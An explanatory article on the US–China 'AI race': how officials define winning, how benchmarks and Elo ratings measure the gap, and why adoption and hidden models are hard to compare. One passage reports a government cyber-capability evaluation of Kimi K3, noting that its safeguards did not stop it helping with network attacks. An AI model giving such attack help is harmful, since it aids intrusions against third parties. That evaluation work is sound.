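# Can a Country Win an AI Race?

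## What does it mean to win an AI race?

The "AI race" usually means the rivalry between countries, chiefly the United States and China, to build the most capable artificial intelligence and gain the most from it. Companies in those two countries make nearly all of the world's strongest AI systems, and both governments see the technology as a source of wealth and military strength. Politicians, executives and journalists often describe the rivalry as a contest that one country will win and the other will lose. In the United States that view is official policy. The White House's *America's AI Action Plan* (2025), published in July, has the words "Winning the Race" on its title page. Its introduction, which CNAS's *Noteworthy* (2025) reprints with comments from researchers at that Washington think tank, begins by asserting that the country is "in a race to achieve global dominance in artificial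 intelligence". The plan predicts that whoever has the largest AI "ecosystem" will set global standards and gain broad economic and military benefits, and it cites an earlier victory as a precedent, "Just like we won the space race".

President Donald Trump has a shorter version: "whoever wins AI wins". He said this to reporters at his golf resort in Ireland on 13 September 2026, according to Superville and Tang's Associated Press report, *Trump downplays the need to check AI development* (2026). He repeated it in capitals the next day in a social media post, which Townhall's *President Trump Isn't Buying the AI Doomsday Talk* (2026) reproduces. The day before Trump spoke in Ireland, Dario Amodei, head of the AI company Anthropic, had urged the industry to slow down so that safety measures could catch up. When a reporter asked Trump whether the industry should slow down or face regulation,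 he replied by invoking the race. He had used the idea the same way in December 2025, when he signed an order against state AI laws and told reporters that "there's only going to be one winner", according to ClickOrlando's *Trump signs executive order to block state AI regulations* (2025). The idea is not only Republican. *The AI Race Isn't Real*, by the law professors Arbel and Tokson (2026), quotes Chuck Schumer, the Democratic leader in the Senate, as warning that a United States that falls behind China on AI "will fall behind everywhere".

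So a good deal of policy rests on the word "win", and the people who use it mean several different things by it.

### What the two sides are building

Today's AI systems are models, which are programs whose behaviour depends on a very large set of numbers called parameters or weights. Developers adjust these numbers by training the model on text and other data. A frontier model is one of the most capable general models at a given time. People usually state a lead in frontier models as a length of time, so a country with a six-month lead has models that its rival will need about six months to match.

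Training a model and running it for customers take computing power, or compute, most of it from specialised chips in data centres. Anthropic's *2028* (2026), a policy paper on the rivalry with China, calls compute the most important ingredient and attributes most past gains in AI performance to using more of it. American companies develop the most capable chips. Since 2022 the US government has restricted sales of the most powerful ones to China, as The Straits Times' *Five ways the US and China clash over AI* (2026) recounts. These export controls, which also cover the machines that make advanced chips, are Washington's main tool for holding China back.

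AI models and their capabilities cross borders more easily than chips do. Some developers release open-weight models, publishing the trained parameters so that anyone with enough hardware can run and modify them. Chinese companies have often done this and won foreign users as a result, though Anthropic reports that they now seem to be keeping their best models to themselves. Developers can also use distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another, usually stronger, model. Distillation is common and often legitimate, but doing it without permission is disputed. The US government has accused half a dozen Chinese companies of distilling American models on an "industrial scale", an accusation China's government calls unfounded.

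### What speakers mean by winning

The meaning closest to an ordinary race is being first to reach artificial general intelligence (AGI), which is roughly AI that can do essentially all the intellectual work people can do. In this sense, a country could win on a particular day. In November 2024 the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, made AGI its top recommendation (The Washington Times, 2024). In its *Recommendations*, the commission asked Congress to fund a "Manhattan Project-like program" for "racing to and acquiring" AGI, modeled on the wartime American project that built the first atomic bomb.

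Nobody has agreed what would have to happen on that day. The commission's definition calls for systems at least as good as humans "across all cognitive domains", and developers can argue for years over whether a system that excels at mathematics but fails at some everyday task qualifies. Trump has loosened the vocabulary further. Republic World's *'Goodbye AI, Hello Super Intelligence'* reports that he told the United Nations General Assembly he prefers "superintelligence", a word researchers normally keep for AI far beyond human ability, as a name for AI in general. The Daily Jagran's *Trump Claims US Leads In 'Superintelligence', Xi Advocates 'AI For All'* (2026) reports that in November 2026 he told Asia-Pacific leaders that the United States already leads the world in it. Reaching a milestone is a poor test of who has won if a president can claim to have reached it by renaming the technology.

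Other officials define winning by market share. Sriram Krishnan, the White House's senior policy adviser on AI, said in September 2025 that "the metric is market share" (Axios, *How the White House defines the AI race with China*, 2025). He meant share of the whole "stack" of chips, models and applications, with most of the world running on the American one. David Sacks, then the White House's AI "czar", said during a panel discussion that if American companies hold 80% of the world market in five years, "it means we won", and that if Huawei, the Chinese maker of phones and AI chips, holds 80%, something went badly wrong (Washington Examiner, *White House AI czar says US must outcompete China in technology innovation*). His two cases leave out the wide range of outcomes in which each country supplies a big part of the world.

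Market share seems only a little easier to check than AGI. Krishnan suggested counting tokens, the fragments of text that models process, but Axios pointed out that this would be especially hard for Chinese systems. The definition of winning also determines how people judge policy. Krishnan defended selling American chips to China, arguing that the sales take revenue from Huawei and slow its progress. Amodei argued at the same event that the chips help Chinese companies build better models, which then compete for the same market. A sale can count as a gain for someone who cares about who sells the chips, but probably counts as a loss for someone who cares about who has the best models. Vivek Chilukuri, a CNAS researcher, also warned that the Action Plan's open talk of "dominance" unsettles allies whose business the United States needs, because they already worry about depending on American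 technology.

Pete Hegseth, the Secretary of War (a post formerly called Secretary of Defense), thinks of winning in military terms. In a memo of 9 January 2026, he ordered the armed forces to pursue "Military AI Dominance" and told them that "speed wins" (Department of War, 2026). He asked for figures on how fast units deploy AI and how often they use it, and he wanted soldiers to have the newest commercial models within 30 days of public release. This is a contest over adoption, the use of AI within a country's own institutions, and a country could lead it while buying models no better than its rival's. Hegseth expected military AI to remain a race "for the foreseeable future".

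Economic growth is another possible prize. In September 2026 Trump wrote that AI might account for as much as 25% of US gross domestic product, as quoted in Financial Express' *From 'hoax' to 'AI Force'* (2026). Growth fits the idea of winning less well than the other prizes do, because one country's gain need not be the other's loss. It also depends heavily on what happens after a model is built. The Action Plan identifies the bottleneck as slow adoption, especially in large, established organisations, and not necessarily the availability of models or tools. It cites health care as a sector that is slow to adopt AI.

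China's leaders have put more of their goals in these terms. A 2017 plan from the State Council, China's cabinet, set a target for Chinese AI to be at a world-leading level by 2030 and for China to be the world's main centre of AI innovation, or one of its main centres, since the Chinese wording allows either reading. The newer AI+ Initiative aims to spread AI through the economy and the state. Neither policy requires the United States to lose. President Xi Jinping avoids the language of a race in public, and in July 2026 he told a conference in Shanghai that AI "should not be a solo performance by a single country". China's aims are still competitive, since it wants world-leading AI, and Xi's offer of open-source tools to developing countries as an alternative to Western systems is a bid for the same users Krishnan wants. But the Chinese government could call its policy a success in 2030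 without having come first in anything.

The most modest meaning of winning an AI race is staying ahead. Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the House, accepted the need for "some guardrails" in September 2026 but did not want the country to "lose our edge". Trump, too, often means only that the United States leads China and that he wants "to keep it that way". A country never finally wins in this sense, because its government has to renew the effort every year to stay ahead.

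Speakers often assume that these measures of winning move together, but they can diverge. In July 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot AI released a model, Kimi K3, that took first place on a coding leaderboard. Sacks, who had defined victory by market share, warned that the United States was in danger of losing the race, as reported in Axios' *Kimi K3's performance bolsters Sacks' case against AI regulation* (2026). First place on one leaderboard is weak evidence about the world market, though a better model may well attract customers later. CIO Dive reported that Sacks also counted out-innovating the competition as an element of winning, alongside building the most infrastructure and the biggest ecosystem. The measures have already diverged in practice. Caleb Withers of CNAS wrote in July 2025 that Chinese open-weight models were beating American ones in both capability and usage, but the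 strongest models overall were American, so which country was ahead depended on the kind of model.

### Why the space race ended

President John F. Kennedy gave the space race an endpoint in 1961 when he set the goal of landing a man on the Moon and returning him safely before the decade was out. Anyone could check whether it had happened, and after the United States did it in July 1969, no other country could be first. Arbel and Tokson call this a "flag-on-the-Moon moment" and argue that AI has none. Developers keep releasing stronger models, and dangerous military uses accumulate along the way with no fixed endpoint.

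Even the Moon landing was a less natural finish line for the space race than it now seems. The Soviet Union had already put the first human in space, so the United States won the part of the contest that it had defined itself. Axios' *AI's global race in the dark* notes that both countries then gave up further human exploration of space for decades. The landing brought the United States prestige but no lasting control over what the Soviet Union could do. People who speak of AI "dominance" seem to want that kind of control.

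Arbel and Tokson argue that for a military lead in AI to become a lasting victory, the leader would have to use it to disable the rival for good: by conquest, by destroying its ability to do AI research, or by a threat of annihilation strong enough to force permanent submission. Few officials who talk of winning have proposed any such thing. Their argument is persuasive against the idea of a final military victory, but much weaker against the wish to stay ahead. They accept that an American lead is worth having, much like a lead in any other competitive industry.

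The atomic bomb is the best counterexample to the view that it doesn't matter who develops a technology first. In the Lowy Institute's *Is the development of AI really a "race"?*, Sam Roggeveen starts from the writer Dan Wang, who sees no "clear end point or a shiny medal for first place" and would rather each country tried to "win the AI future" by building power stations and factories and getting businesses to use AI. Roggeveen agrees that "race" is an unsatisfactory word, but points out that the Second World War would have gone differently if Nazi Germany, Japan or the Soviet Union had built the bomb first. Coming second or third during the Cold War seems to have mattered much less. He thinks whether AI is a race depends on whether it becomes a weapon greater than the nuclear bomb, and on whether the United States and China are in a struggle for survival or a long contest for advantage.

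People who believe in the strongest version of an AI race think the finish line is what the philosopher Nick Bostrom named a decisive strategic advantage, superiority great enough to permit complete world domination. Wang doubts that AI will provide it, because China is behind "but not by years" and could follow closely. His doubt would not apply if the advantage were decisive at once, before the follower caught up.

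A country or company can want to lead an AI race without believing the race has a finish line. Anthropic, for example, wrote in a May 2026 paper that "race" can give a false impression of a point after which one side has conclusively won. It described an ongoing contest on four fronts: the capability of models, adoption at home, distribution abroad, and political stability through the economic upheaval. Yet it also wants the United States and its allies to secure a lead of 12 to 24 months by 2028, about when it expects AI to transform economies and the balance of power. Anthropic sells frontier models and stands to gain when governments hold back its Chinese competitors, so its evidence deserves close scrutiny, but its argument is coherent. If the rules and habits of an AI-dependent world take shape within a few years, the country that leads during those years may have an outsized say in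 them, even if no one ever conclusively wins.

### What a meaningful win would need

Even without an agreed finish line, "winning" can mean more than being ahead this month, but three things would have to be true.

To win an AI race, a country would need a lead that holds or grows even while its rival tries hard to catch up. If a country were ahead in the spring but level by the autumn, its government would struggle to point to anything it had won.

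The leading country would also have to turn its lead into power: military strength its rival cannot offset, growth the rival cannot share in, or products that other countries cannot easily do without. A high test score alone provides none of these. This condition affects the first, because how long a lead must last depends on how quickly its holder can use it. A six-month lead in models gives an army almost no advantage if it needs two years to turn a better model into better operations, but six months could be ample if the model can find and exploit weaknesses in a rival's computer networks within days. Anthropic leans towards the faster timeline and expects governments to field some new military capabilities in "weeks, not years".

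Someone would also have to be able to tell who is ahead. A government can use a lead to deter or bargain only if its rival believes the lead exists, and a government that wrongly thinks it is behind may take great risks to catch up. Hegseth's memo shows how much can depend on this judgement, since he instructed his department to accept that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment" (AI systems not reliably doing what their users intend). The tools for judging who is ahead are poor. Chilukuri noted in 2025 that the United States had no standing capacity for net assessment of new technologies, the long-term comparison of two rivals' strengths and weaknesses. The intelligence agencies usually study foreign countries, the Commerce Department studies the American economy, and the two rarely combine their findings.

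## How far apart are the United States and China?

Among publicly available AI models, the best American ones are ahead of the best Chinese ones. Most careful estimates from 2026 put the lead between four and nine months. But analysts that year also described the gap as 3%, as 18 points on an index, and as negligible, sometimes for the same models. They used different tests and combined the scores into one number in different ways.

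### Leads in months

Researchers compare models with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test questions or tasks. No benchmark covers everything, so Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, combines many of them in its Epoch Capabilities Index. The method comes from item response theory, which psychologists developed for exams. Epoch assumes that each model has a single underlying ability, and that each benchmark has a difficulty (the ability a model needs to score 50%) and a slope (how sharply scores rise with ability). It then looks for the values that best predict all the recorded scores. This lets Epoch compare two models that were never tested on the same benchmark. The blogger scaling01 explains the method at length in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (2026).

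Epoch measures the American lead by taking the best Chinese model on a given day and finding how long ago the best American model last scored no higher, treating scores within one point of each other as equal. It repeats this for every day with scores for both countries. In an analysis of models up to December 2025, Epoch found an average gap of seven months since 2023, with a minimum of four and a maximum of 14. The maximum comes from GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023 and no Chinese model surpassed until May 2024. Every model that led the index in those years was American.

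Moonshot AI released Kimi K2.6 on 20 April 2026, and it scores 151.6 in Epoch AI's later data. The first American model to pass that level was Google's Gemini 3 Pro, released on 18 November 2025, which scores 153.5, so Kimi K2.6 was about five months behind. This estimate is uncertain because Epoch's uncertainty range for Kimi K2.6, 148 to 159, overlaps with the range of 155 to 166 for GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released three days later. Epoch also found that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January 2026. Nearly all the leading Chinese models in its earlier analysis were open-weight, so four months is a reasonable estimate of the gap between the two countries in early 2026. That estimate becomes less reliable if Chinese companies keep their best models closed.

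The US government's testing body, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, arrived at a slightly longer lag. CAISI (2026), as it is known, published its evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro in May and called it the most capable Chinese model it had tested. CAISI drew on 16 benchmarks and 35 models and gave equal weight to hacking, software engineering, natural science, abstract reasoning and mathematics. It used a simpler form of item response theory than Epoch's, in which the probability that a model solves a task is

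σ(θ − δ),

where θ is the model's ability, δ is the task's difficulty, and σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. A model whose ability equals the difficulty succeeds half the time. CAISI then stretches the ability scale so that 400 extra points multiply the odds of success by ten.

DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800 on this scale and GPT-5.5 scored 1,260. GPT-5.5's odds of solving a given task are therefore about 14 times as high, so it has about a 93% chance of solving a task that DeepSeek V4 Pro has a 50% chance of solving. The closest American match to DeepSeek V4 Pro was GPT-5, which was then about eight months old.

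On the benchmarks DeepSeek chose, its model roughly matched GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, which suggested a gap of about two months. CAISI's tests gave similar results in some subjects. On three mathematics contests, the model scored within three percentage points of GPT-5.5. But it fell far behind on two tests with content that developers were unlikely to have seen, scoring 46% to GPT-5.5's 79% on abstract puzzles and 44% to 78% on translating software between programming languages. On hacking challenges, it scored 32% to GPT-5.5's 71%.

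CAISI's estimate of an eight-month gap seems more credible than DeepSeek's estimate of two months, since a developer can pick flattering tests and its model may have been trained on public test questions. CAISI also committed to its benchmarks before it had the results. But outsiders cannot rerun its private tests, and CAISI is part of the US government. The Decoder, in *China is falling behind in the AI race*, suspects a political agenda and points out that CAISI's chart shows the gap widening, while one from the testing company Artificial Analysis shows it roughly constant.

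### Why "2.7%" misleads

The figure that did most to spread the idea that China had caught up came from the *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), a yearly survey of the field by Stanford HAI, a Stanford University institute. The top American model led by 2.7% in March 2026, and Stanford HAI wrote that the performance gap had "effectively closed".

The data come from Arena, a website where people type a request, read answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. Arena converts the votes into ratings similar to chess Elo ratings. In March 2026 Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had 1,503 points and the best Chinese model, Dola-Seed-2.0 Preview, had 1,464. The difference of 39 points is 2.7% of the Chinese model's rating.

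That division has no meaning, because the zero on an Elo scale is arbitrary. Arena could add 1,000 points to every model without changing any prediction, and the gap would drop to 1.6%. If it took 1,000 points away, the gap would grow to 8.4%. Percentages of temperature fail in the same way, since 20°C is not twice as hot as 10°C. Only the difference between two ratings carries information, and the Elo formula converts a difference of *d* points into the chance that voters prefer the higher-rated model:

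P = 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

A 39-point gap means people would prefer the American model to the Chinese one in about 56 of every 100 comparisons, which is a small edge.

An older comparison in the same report shows the problem more clearly. In May 2023, GPT-4 led Vicuna-13B, a small open-weight model, by 174 points, which Stanford HAI gives as 15.2%. By the formula, voters would have preferred GPT-4 about 73% of the time, and few people who used both would have described it as 15% better.

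Even the 56% is an imperfect measure of capability, because it records which answer people prefer. Many requests are easy enough for both models to handle well, and voters cannot always tell which of two answers to a hard question is correct, so two models can split the vote almost evenly even when one can do much harder work. Stanford HAI itself cites research by Singh and colleagues suggesting that a high Arena ranking may partly reflect adaptation to the platform, since some developers can test several variants there and get more data from it than others.

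The top American rating on Arena rose from 1,405 in February 2025 to 1,503 in March 2026, or about 7.5 points a month. At that pace, the 39-point gap is roughly five months of progress, which is close to Epoch's estimate for the same period. Stanford HAI called the gap closed and Epoch would put it at four or five months, but they may be describing the same gap.

According to *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026), a ChinaTechNews report, Bloomberg Intelligence put the shortfall of Chinese models at 6% in June, down from 9% in May and an average of 10% to 15% over the year before. A percentage gap makes more sense when the score is the share of tasks solved, because zero then means that a model solved none. But the gap still shrinks when a test gets too easy, even if the models are no closer in ability. On one of the mathematics contests in CAISI's table, DeepSeek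 V4 Pro and GPT-5.5 both scored 96%, although they were far apart on harder material.

### Kimi K3 and the claim that China had caught up

The argument intensified on 16 July 2026, when Moonshot AI announced Kimi K3, a model with 2.8 trillion parameters, and promised to publish its weights by 27 July. Kimi K3's first place on a coding leaderboard, which worried David Sacks, was in Arena's ranking for front-end coding, which covers web pages and other things users see. Axios' *China's open-weight Kimi model stuns AI world with frontier-level results* (2026) reported that developers in blind tests preferred its front-end coding to that of every leading American model, including Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Kimi K3 tied with GPT-5.6 Sol in Arena's general text ranking and came third on the Artificial Analysis index, behind Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol.

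OpenAI had released GPT-5.6 Sol only a week earlier, and Fable 5 was 37 days old, so anyone going by these rankings could reasonably measure the gap in weeks. The day after the launch, Axios ran the headline *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026). Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute wrote a report titled "China has caught up in frontier AI". The Flanders-China Chamber of Commerce's *Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S* recounts his argument that Kimi K3 had overturned the "conventional wisdom" that Chinese models lag by six to eight months. Interconnects' *kimi k3 the open weights escalation* more cautiously estimated that a gap of six to nine months had shrunk to perhaps three to five.

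A week after the launch, the UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and CAISI published a joint test of the model's hacking ability, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). It describes two exercises. The first, ExploitBench, gives a model 41 known flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs web programs, and measures how far it gets towards exploiting them. The most serious outcome is arbitrary code execution, which lets an attacker run any program on the target's machine. Kimi K3 achieved this on none of the flaws, while the best American models achieved it on an average of 20. Kimi K3 made partial progress on many tasks and scored 32% overall, against 76% for the leading American models, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*.

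The second exercise was a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours. Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, and the best American models reached step 28.5. Kimi K3 finished the attack in one of its ten attempts, and the best American models finished it in six or seven.

The testers called their results preliminary. To measure the full abilities of the American models, they had switched off safeguards that stay on in the versions sold to the public. The simulated network had no defenders. Kimi K3's overall hacking score is also less certain than the others because it rested on ExploitBench alone. Even so, these limitations are unlikely to account for the gap between 0 and 20 successes. Kimi K3 is still a concern, because its own safeguards did not stop it from helping with attacks, and the testers judged that it could break into small, weakly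 defended networks by itself.

The hacking test measured the gap in one skill, while Scaling01 tried to measure the gap in general ability. On the Artificial Analysis index, Kimi K3 was 1.2 to 1.6 months behind, measured against the American models just below and just above it. On an unofficial score computed by Epoch's method, it was 4.4 to 5.3 months behind. Scaling01 prefers the longer estimate because the Artificial Analysis index at the time gave 58% of its weight to short coding tasks and "agentic" work, in which a model uses tools over many steps. Moonshot's own selection of 35 benchmarks was narrower still, with 24 testing vision or agentic work and none testing hacking, biology or serious mathematics. In Epoch's early results on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, Kimi K3 was still behind GPT-5.2 Pro, a seven-month-old model. Another blogger, thezvi, noted in *On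 Kimi K3* that the unofficial Epoch score put the model exactly on the existing Chinese trend line, which is some evidence against a sudden leap.

Scaling01 also distinguishes two lags that people tend to merge. The first, which Epoch and CAISI measure, is how long ago American models were as good as the best Chinese model is today. The second is how long China will need to match today's best American model, and it can be longer than the first if the leader is speeding up. For Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April 2026 and gave only to selected organisations, scaling01 projected a Chinese equivalent around March 2027, 11 months later. That projection depends on trend lines drawn through a few models, so it is closer to an informed guess than a measurement.

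Fedasiuk was partly right but claimed too much. Kimi K3 had caught up in web design and much everyday coding. It was probably four to five months behind on broad measures, and further behind in writing working attacks. NDTV's *Chinese AI Is Catching Up To The US Faster Than Before* reports a UK AISI estimate that leading Chinese open-weight models were four to seven months behind in mid-2026, down from six to ten months for most of 2025.

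### From 3 points to 18 in five weeks

In the autumn the apparent gap narrowed further, then widened very quickly. On 9 October 2026 China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) reported that Bloomberg Intelligence put the gap at about 3%, the lowest on record, after DeepSeek released V4.1 Flash in September. China Daily is a state newspaper, but it also quoted a former head of a Chinese government research academy on Chinese models' weaknesses in demanding reasoning and in using tools. On 26 October 박's *중국 AI, 미국 턱밑 추격…문샷AI·딥시크 'AA 평가' 최상위권* (2026), in the South Korean newspaper ETNews, reported that Moonshot's newer Kimi K3.1 Pro was fourth on the Artificial Analysis index, three points behind the American leader.

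Two days later Artificial Analysis replaced the index. IT之家's *Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index v5 基准上线* (2026) reports that 60% of the weight now rests on private questions or hidden answers, so that developers can no longer train on the test. The new index also gives more weight to long practical tasks. In one of them, a model gets credit only for code that the maintainers of real software projects would accept. On the new index Claude Opus 5.5 scored 58 and Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 46. The change of index alone widened the gap between the leader and the best open-weight model from 3 points to 12.

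An updated version of DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash, the model behind the 3% headline, scored 32. By late November, the gap between the leading American and Chinese models was 18 points, with Claude Fable 5.2 at 65 and Kimi K3.1 Pro at 47, according to Tom's Hardware's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*. Most of the last six points of that gap came from a better American model.

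The new index is probably a fairer test of general ability, because it is harder to prepare for. But part of the change comes from measuring different things. For instance, Artificial Analysis now counts how often a model makes up facts, and Chinese models do worse on that. American models do not lead on every test in the new index, however. Kimi K3.1 Pro had the best score of any model on Terminal-Bench 4.0, one of the two coding tests, but it got 37% on HLE-Diamond, a set of very hard academic questions, against 68% for Claude Opus 5.5. Artificial Analysis cautions that the index may not apply directly to every use.

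Estimates of the gap in months changed much less than the gap in points. Tom's Hardware cites an Epoch comparison that put the Chinese model GLM 5.3 six to seven months behind Claude Opus 5.5, and reports another estimate that the gap could reach nine months as American chip rules and defences against distillation tighten. The gap in hacking is less certain. 박 reported that DeepSeek had come second overall in a cybersecurity evaluation, which looks at odds with the July test. But a rank doesn't show the size of the gap, and if the American models in that evaluation had their safeguards on, they would have scored below their full ability.

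All these comparisons leave out models that companies have built but not released. American companies have some, as Mythos Preview shows. If Chinese companies have fewer, the real lead is longer than the public one, and nobody outside the companies can say by how much.

### Research, people and power

Which country leads in AI research depends on whether one counts all papers or only the most cited. According to the 2025 edition of Stanford's AI Index, China produced 23.2% of the world's AI publications in 2023, the largest share of any country, and received 22.6% of citations. American institutions had 50 of that year's 100 most-cited papers, compared with 34 for China.

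Many of the researchers China trains work in the United States, which also complicates comparing the two countries by counting researchers. In *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, Qian cites research that followed 100 Chinese-origin AI researchers who worked at American institutions in 2019. In 2025, 87 of them were still at American institutions. Researchers of Chinese origin made up 35.7% of the top AI researchers in the United States that year. Qian, who studies Chinese AI at the research organisation GovAI, argues that a few famous returnees, such as Moonshot's chief executive Yang Zhilin, have made the number of researchers returning to China look larger than it is.

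China generates about twice as much electricity as the United States, which matters because data centres use so much, but this lead is easy to overrate. China has about four times as many people, so it generates less per person, and industry uses almost two-thirds of its electricity. Qian's main objection is that electricity can't replace advanced chips, which China lacks. Cheap power does help Chinese companies run less efficient chips.

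China is far ahead in industrial robots. According to the International Federation of Robotics, Chinese factories installed about 295,000 in 2024, more than half of the world total, while American factories installed about 34,000. China also had 470 robots per 10,000 factory employees in 2023, compared with 295 in the United States. These are mostly mechanical arms that weld, lift or assemble, and many follow fixed programs with little AI. The figures show how readily Chinese industry automates, which may help it use AI later, but they do not measure AI itself.

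The published figures for American and Chinese driverless taxis are not directly comparable. Stanford HAI reports that the American company Waymo reached about 450,000 trips a week in 2025, and that Apollo Go, the Chinese service, completed 11 million fully driverless rides, which averages about 210,000 a week over a year. But Waymo's figure is a level it reached, not an average, and Apollo Go was growing fast, so the gap at any one moment is unclear.

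### Who uses AI more?

Sriram Krishnan wanted to judge the race by tokens, and that measure favours China on OpenRouter, a service that lets software developers choose among models from many companies. China Daily reports that over 30 days to early October 2026, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash processed about 85 trillion tokens there, more than any other model, and Z.ai's GLM 5.3 Flash came third with about 55 trillion. But OpenRouter is a poor guide to the whole market, because it attracts developers who shop around, often on price, and most use of ChatGPT or Gemini never passes through it.

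Surveys of AI adoption in the two countries contradict one another, mostly because the pollsters asked different groups different questions. In IBM's *Global AI Adoption Index 2022*, a poll of 7,502 senior business decision-makers in several countries, 58% of Chinese respondents and 25% of Americans said their companies were actively using AI. In 2024 the software company SAS and the research firm Coleman Parkes surveyed 1,600 people who made decisions about generative AI, the kind that produces text or images, or about data analytics. In that survey, 83% of Chinese respondents and 65% of Americans said their organisations used generative AI, but more Americans than Chinese (24% against 19%) said their organisations had fully implemented it.

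The 65% comes from a SAS survey of people whose job was AI or data, so it is not the share of American companies using AI. At about the same time, in February 2024, the US Census Bureau's regular business survey put that share at 5.4%. The bureau samples about 1.2 million firms of all sizes, most of them small, and it asked whether they had used AI to produce goods or services in the previous two weeks. Comparing countries using the SAS survey compares two groups of specialists and tells us little about the two economies.

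The figures for individuals are also hard to reconcile. The China Internet Network Information Center, an official body, counted 515 million users of generative AI in China in June 2025, or 36.5% of the population. Microsoft estimated that about 16% of working-age people in China and 28% in the United States used AI in the second half of 2025. Its estimates come from data its own products collect, adjusted for differences between countries, and may well miss use of Chinese apps on phones. The Pew Research Center surveyed 5,123 American adults in early 2025 and found that 34% had ever used ChatGPT. That is close to the Chinese official figure, but Pew asked about only one product and counted any use, however long ago.

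Depending on the reputable source cited, therefore, China leads in adoption by a wide margin, the two countries are about level, or the United States leads by 12 percentage points. All of these figures are at least a year old, and AI use has grown quickly. Asking representative samples of firms or people in both countries the same question would settle much more than any of these figures can.

| Measure | Who leads | By how much | Date | Main weakness |
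|---|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI's Capabilities Index | United States | 7 months on average (range 4–14) | 2023 to 2025 | One score for all skills, with wide uncertainty |
| CAISI's tests of DeepSeek V4 Pro | United States | About 8 months | May 2026 | Some tests are private, and the tester is a US agency |
| Arena ratings in Stanford HAI's report | United States | 39 points, or about 56% of votes | March 2026 | Measures what voters prefer |
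| Full code execution in the test by UK AISI and CAISI | United States | 20 of 41 tasks against 0 | July 2026 | Preliminary, and covers one skill |
| Artificial Analysis index, as reported by Tom's Hardware | United States | 65 points against 47 | November 2026 | A new version in October quadrupled the gap |
| Bloomberg Intelligence's gap, as reported by China Daily | United States | About 3% | October 2026 | Percentages shrink as tests get easier |
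| Tokens processed on OpenRouter | China | First and third most-used models | October 2026 | One platform, popular with price-conscious developers |
| AI research papers | China on volume, United States on top papers | 23.2% of all papers for China; 50 of the top 100 against 34 for the United States | 2023 | Old data, and counting says little about importance |
| Electricity generation, from Qian | China in total, United States per person | About twice as much in total | 2026 | Does not make up for a lack of advanced chips |
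| Industrial robots installed | China | About 295,000 against 34,000 | 2024 | Many of the robots use little AI |
| Adoption by companies | Disputed | China ahead by 18 points on any use of generative AI, United States by 5 on full implementation | 2024 | Respondents were AI and data specialists |
| Adoption by individuals | Disputed | From rough parity to a US lead of 12 points | 2025 | Different questions and methods in each country |

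## Why can rival states not settle who is ahead?

Better benchmarks would settle only part of the dispute over American and Chinese models. If one trusted laboratory ran the same private tests on every release from both countries, developers could no longer pick their most flattering results, and analysts could stop arguing over scores. But the laboratory could test only the models that companies release. A government also wants to know what its rival is holding back, how well the rival's armed forces use the models they have, and how much any of this would matter in a crisis.

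### What tests cannot reach

Companies train and use models for some time before they sell them, and they never sell some models at all. Carlos Perez of the security company TrustedSec, quoted in the national security publication The Cipher Brief, points out that China also runs models the public cannot use. He thinks the real gap "may be smaller or larger than public comparisons suggest".

The gap between two countries' public models matches the real gap only if companies in both countries hold new models back for the same length of time. Suppose the best public Chinese model is six months behind the best public American one, and American companies hold new models back for five months while Chinese companies do so for two. The real gap is then nine months. If the delays were swapped, it would be three months. Outsiders know neither delay, and a company can lengthen its own without telling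 anyone.

Governments could tell each other about their AI capabilities, but they often have good reasons not to. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager point out in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (2023) that even a demonstration can provoke a rival into competing harder. States sometimes show a weapon to deter rivals, as the United States and the Soviet Union did with their hydrogen bomb tests of 1952 and 1953. But some AI capabilities would lose their value if demonstrated. For example, if a government proves it can break into a particular network, the owner learns what to repair.

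Military use of AI is even harder to see. The Cipher Brief reports that American forces have run commercial models on classified networks and that DeepSeek plays a part in modernising the Chinese army's health care. Outsiders learn almost nothing about how well either force uses AI. Aaron Estes, a former defence and intelligence official, told the publication that once models are "good enough", the advantage goes to whoever deploys them faster, has better operational data, connects them to command systems and is willing to rely on them. Public benchmarks do not measure these factors.

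Even the owner of a military system may not know before a war how well it will work. Estes notes that such a system has to work with incomplete data, against an enemy who is trying to deceive it. Peacetime tests can only partly reproduce those conditions; the simulated network in the Kimi K3 hacking test, for instance, had no defenders.

Even if the American and Chinese governments published everything, they could still disagree about who was ahead because they have different goals. In their annual threat assessment, released on 18 March 2026, American intelligence agencies called China the "most capable competitor" in AI and judged that it aims to displace the United States as the global leader by 2030, according to The Cipher Brief. China's 2017 plan is less clear about whether the country aims to come first. Analysts who accept the agencies' reading will probably look first at whether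 the best Chinese model is overtaking the best American one, while those who think China mainly wants AI throughout its economy will look at its use in factories and hospitals and may reach a different verdict from the same facts.

### Who gains from a lead or a lag

Most public statements about who is ahead come from people with something to gain from the answer. On 30 September 2025 Howard Lutnick, the Commerce Secretary, announced the results of tests that CAISI, part of his department, had run on DeepSeek's models. He said they made clear that "American AI dominates, with DeepSeek trailing far behind". NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, the press release that carried his statement, compares three DeepSeek models with four American ones on 19 benchmarks. The results partly supported him. The best American model won on almost all the benchmarks,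 and in software engineering and hacking it solved over 20% more tasks than the best DeepSeek model. But the same release reports that downloads of DeepSeek's models had risen by nearly 1,000% since January, which counts against his claim if winning means market share. Lutnick also used the results to warn against relying on foreign AI, which is an argument for buying American.

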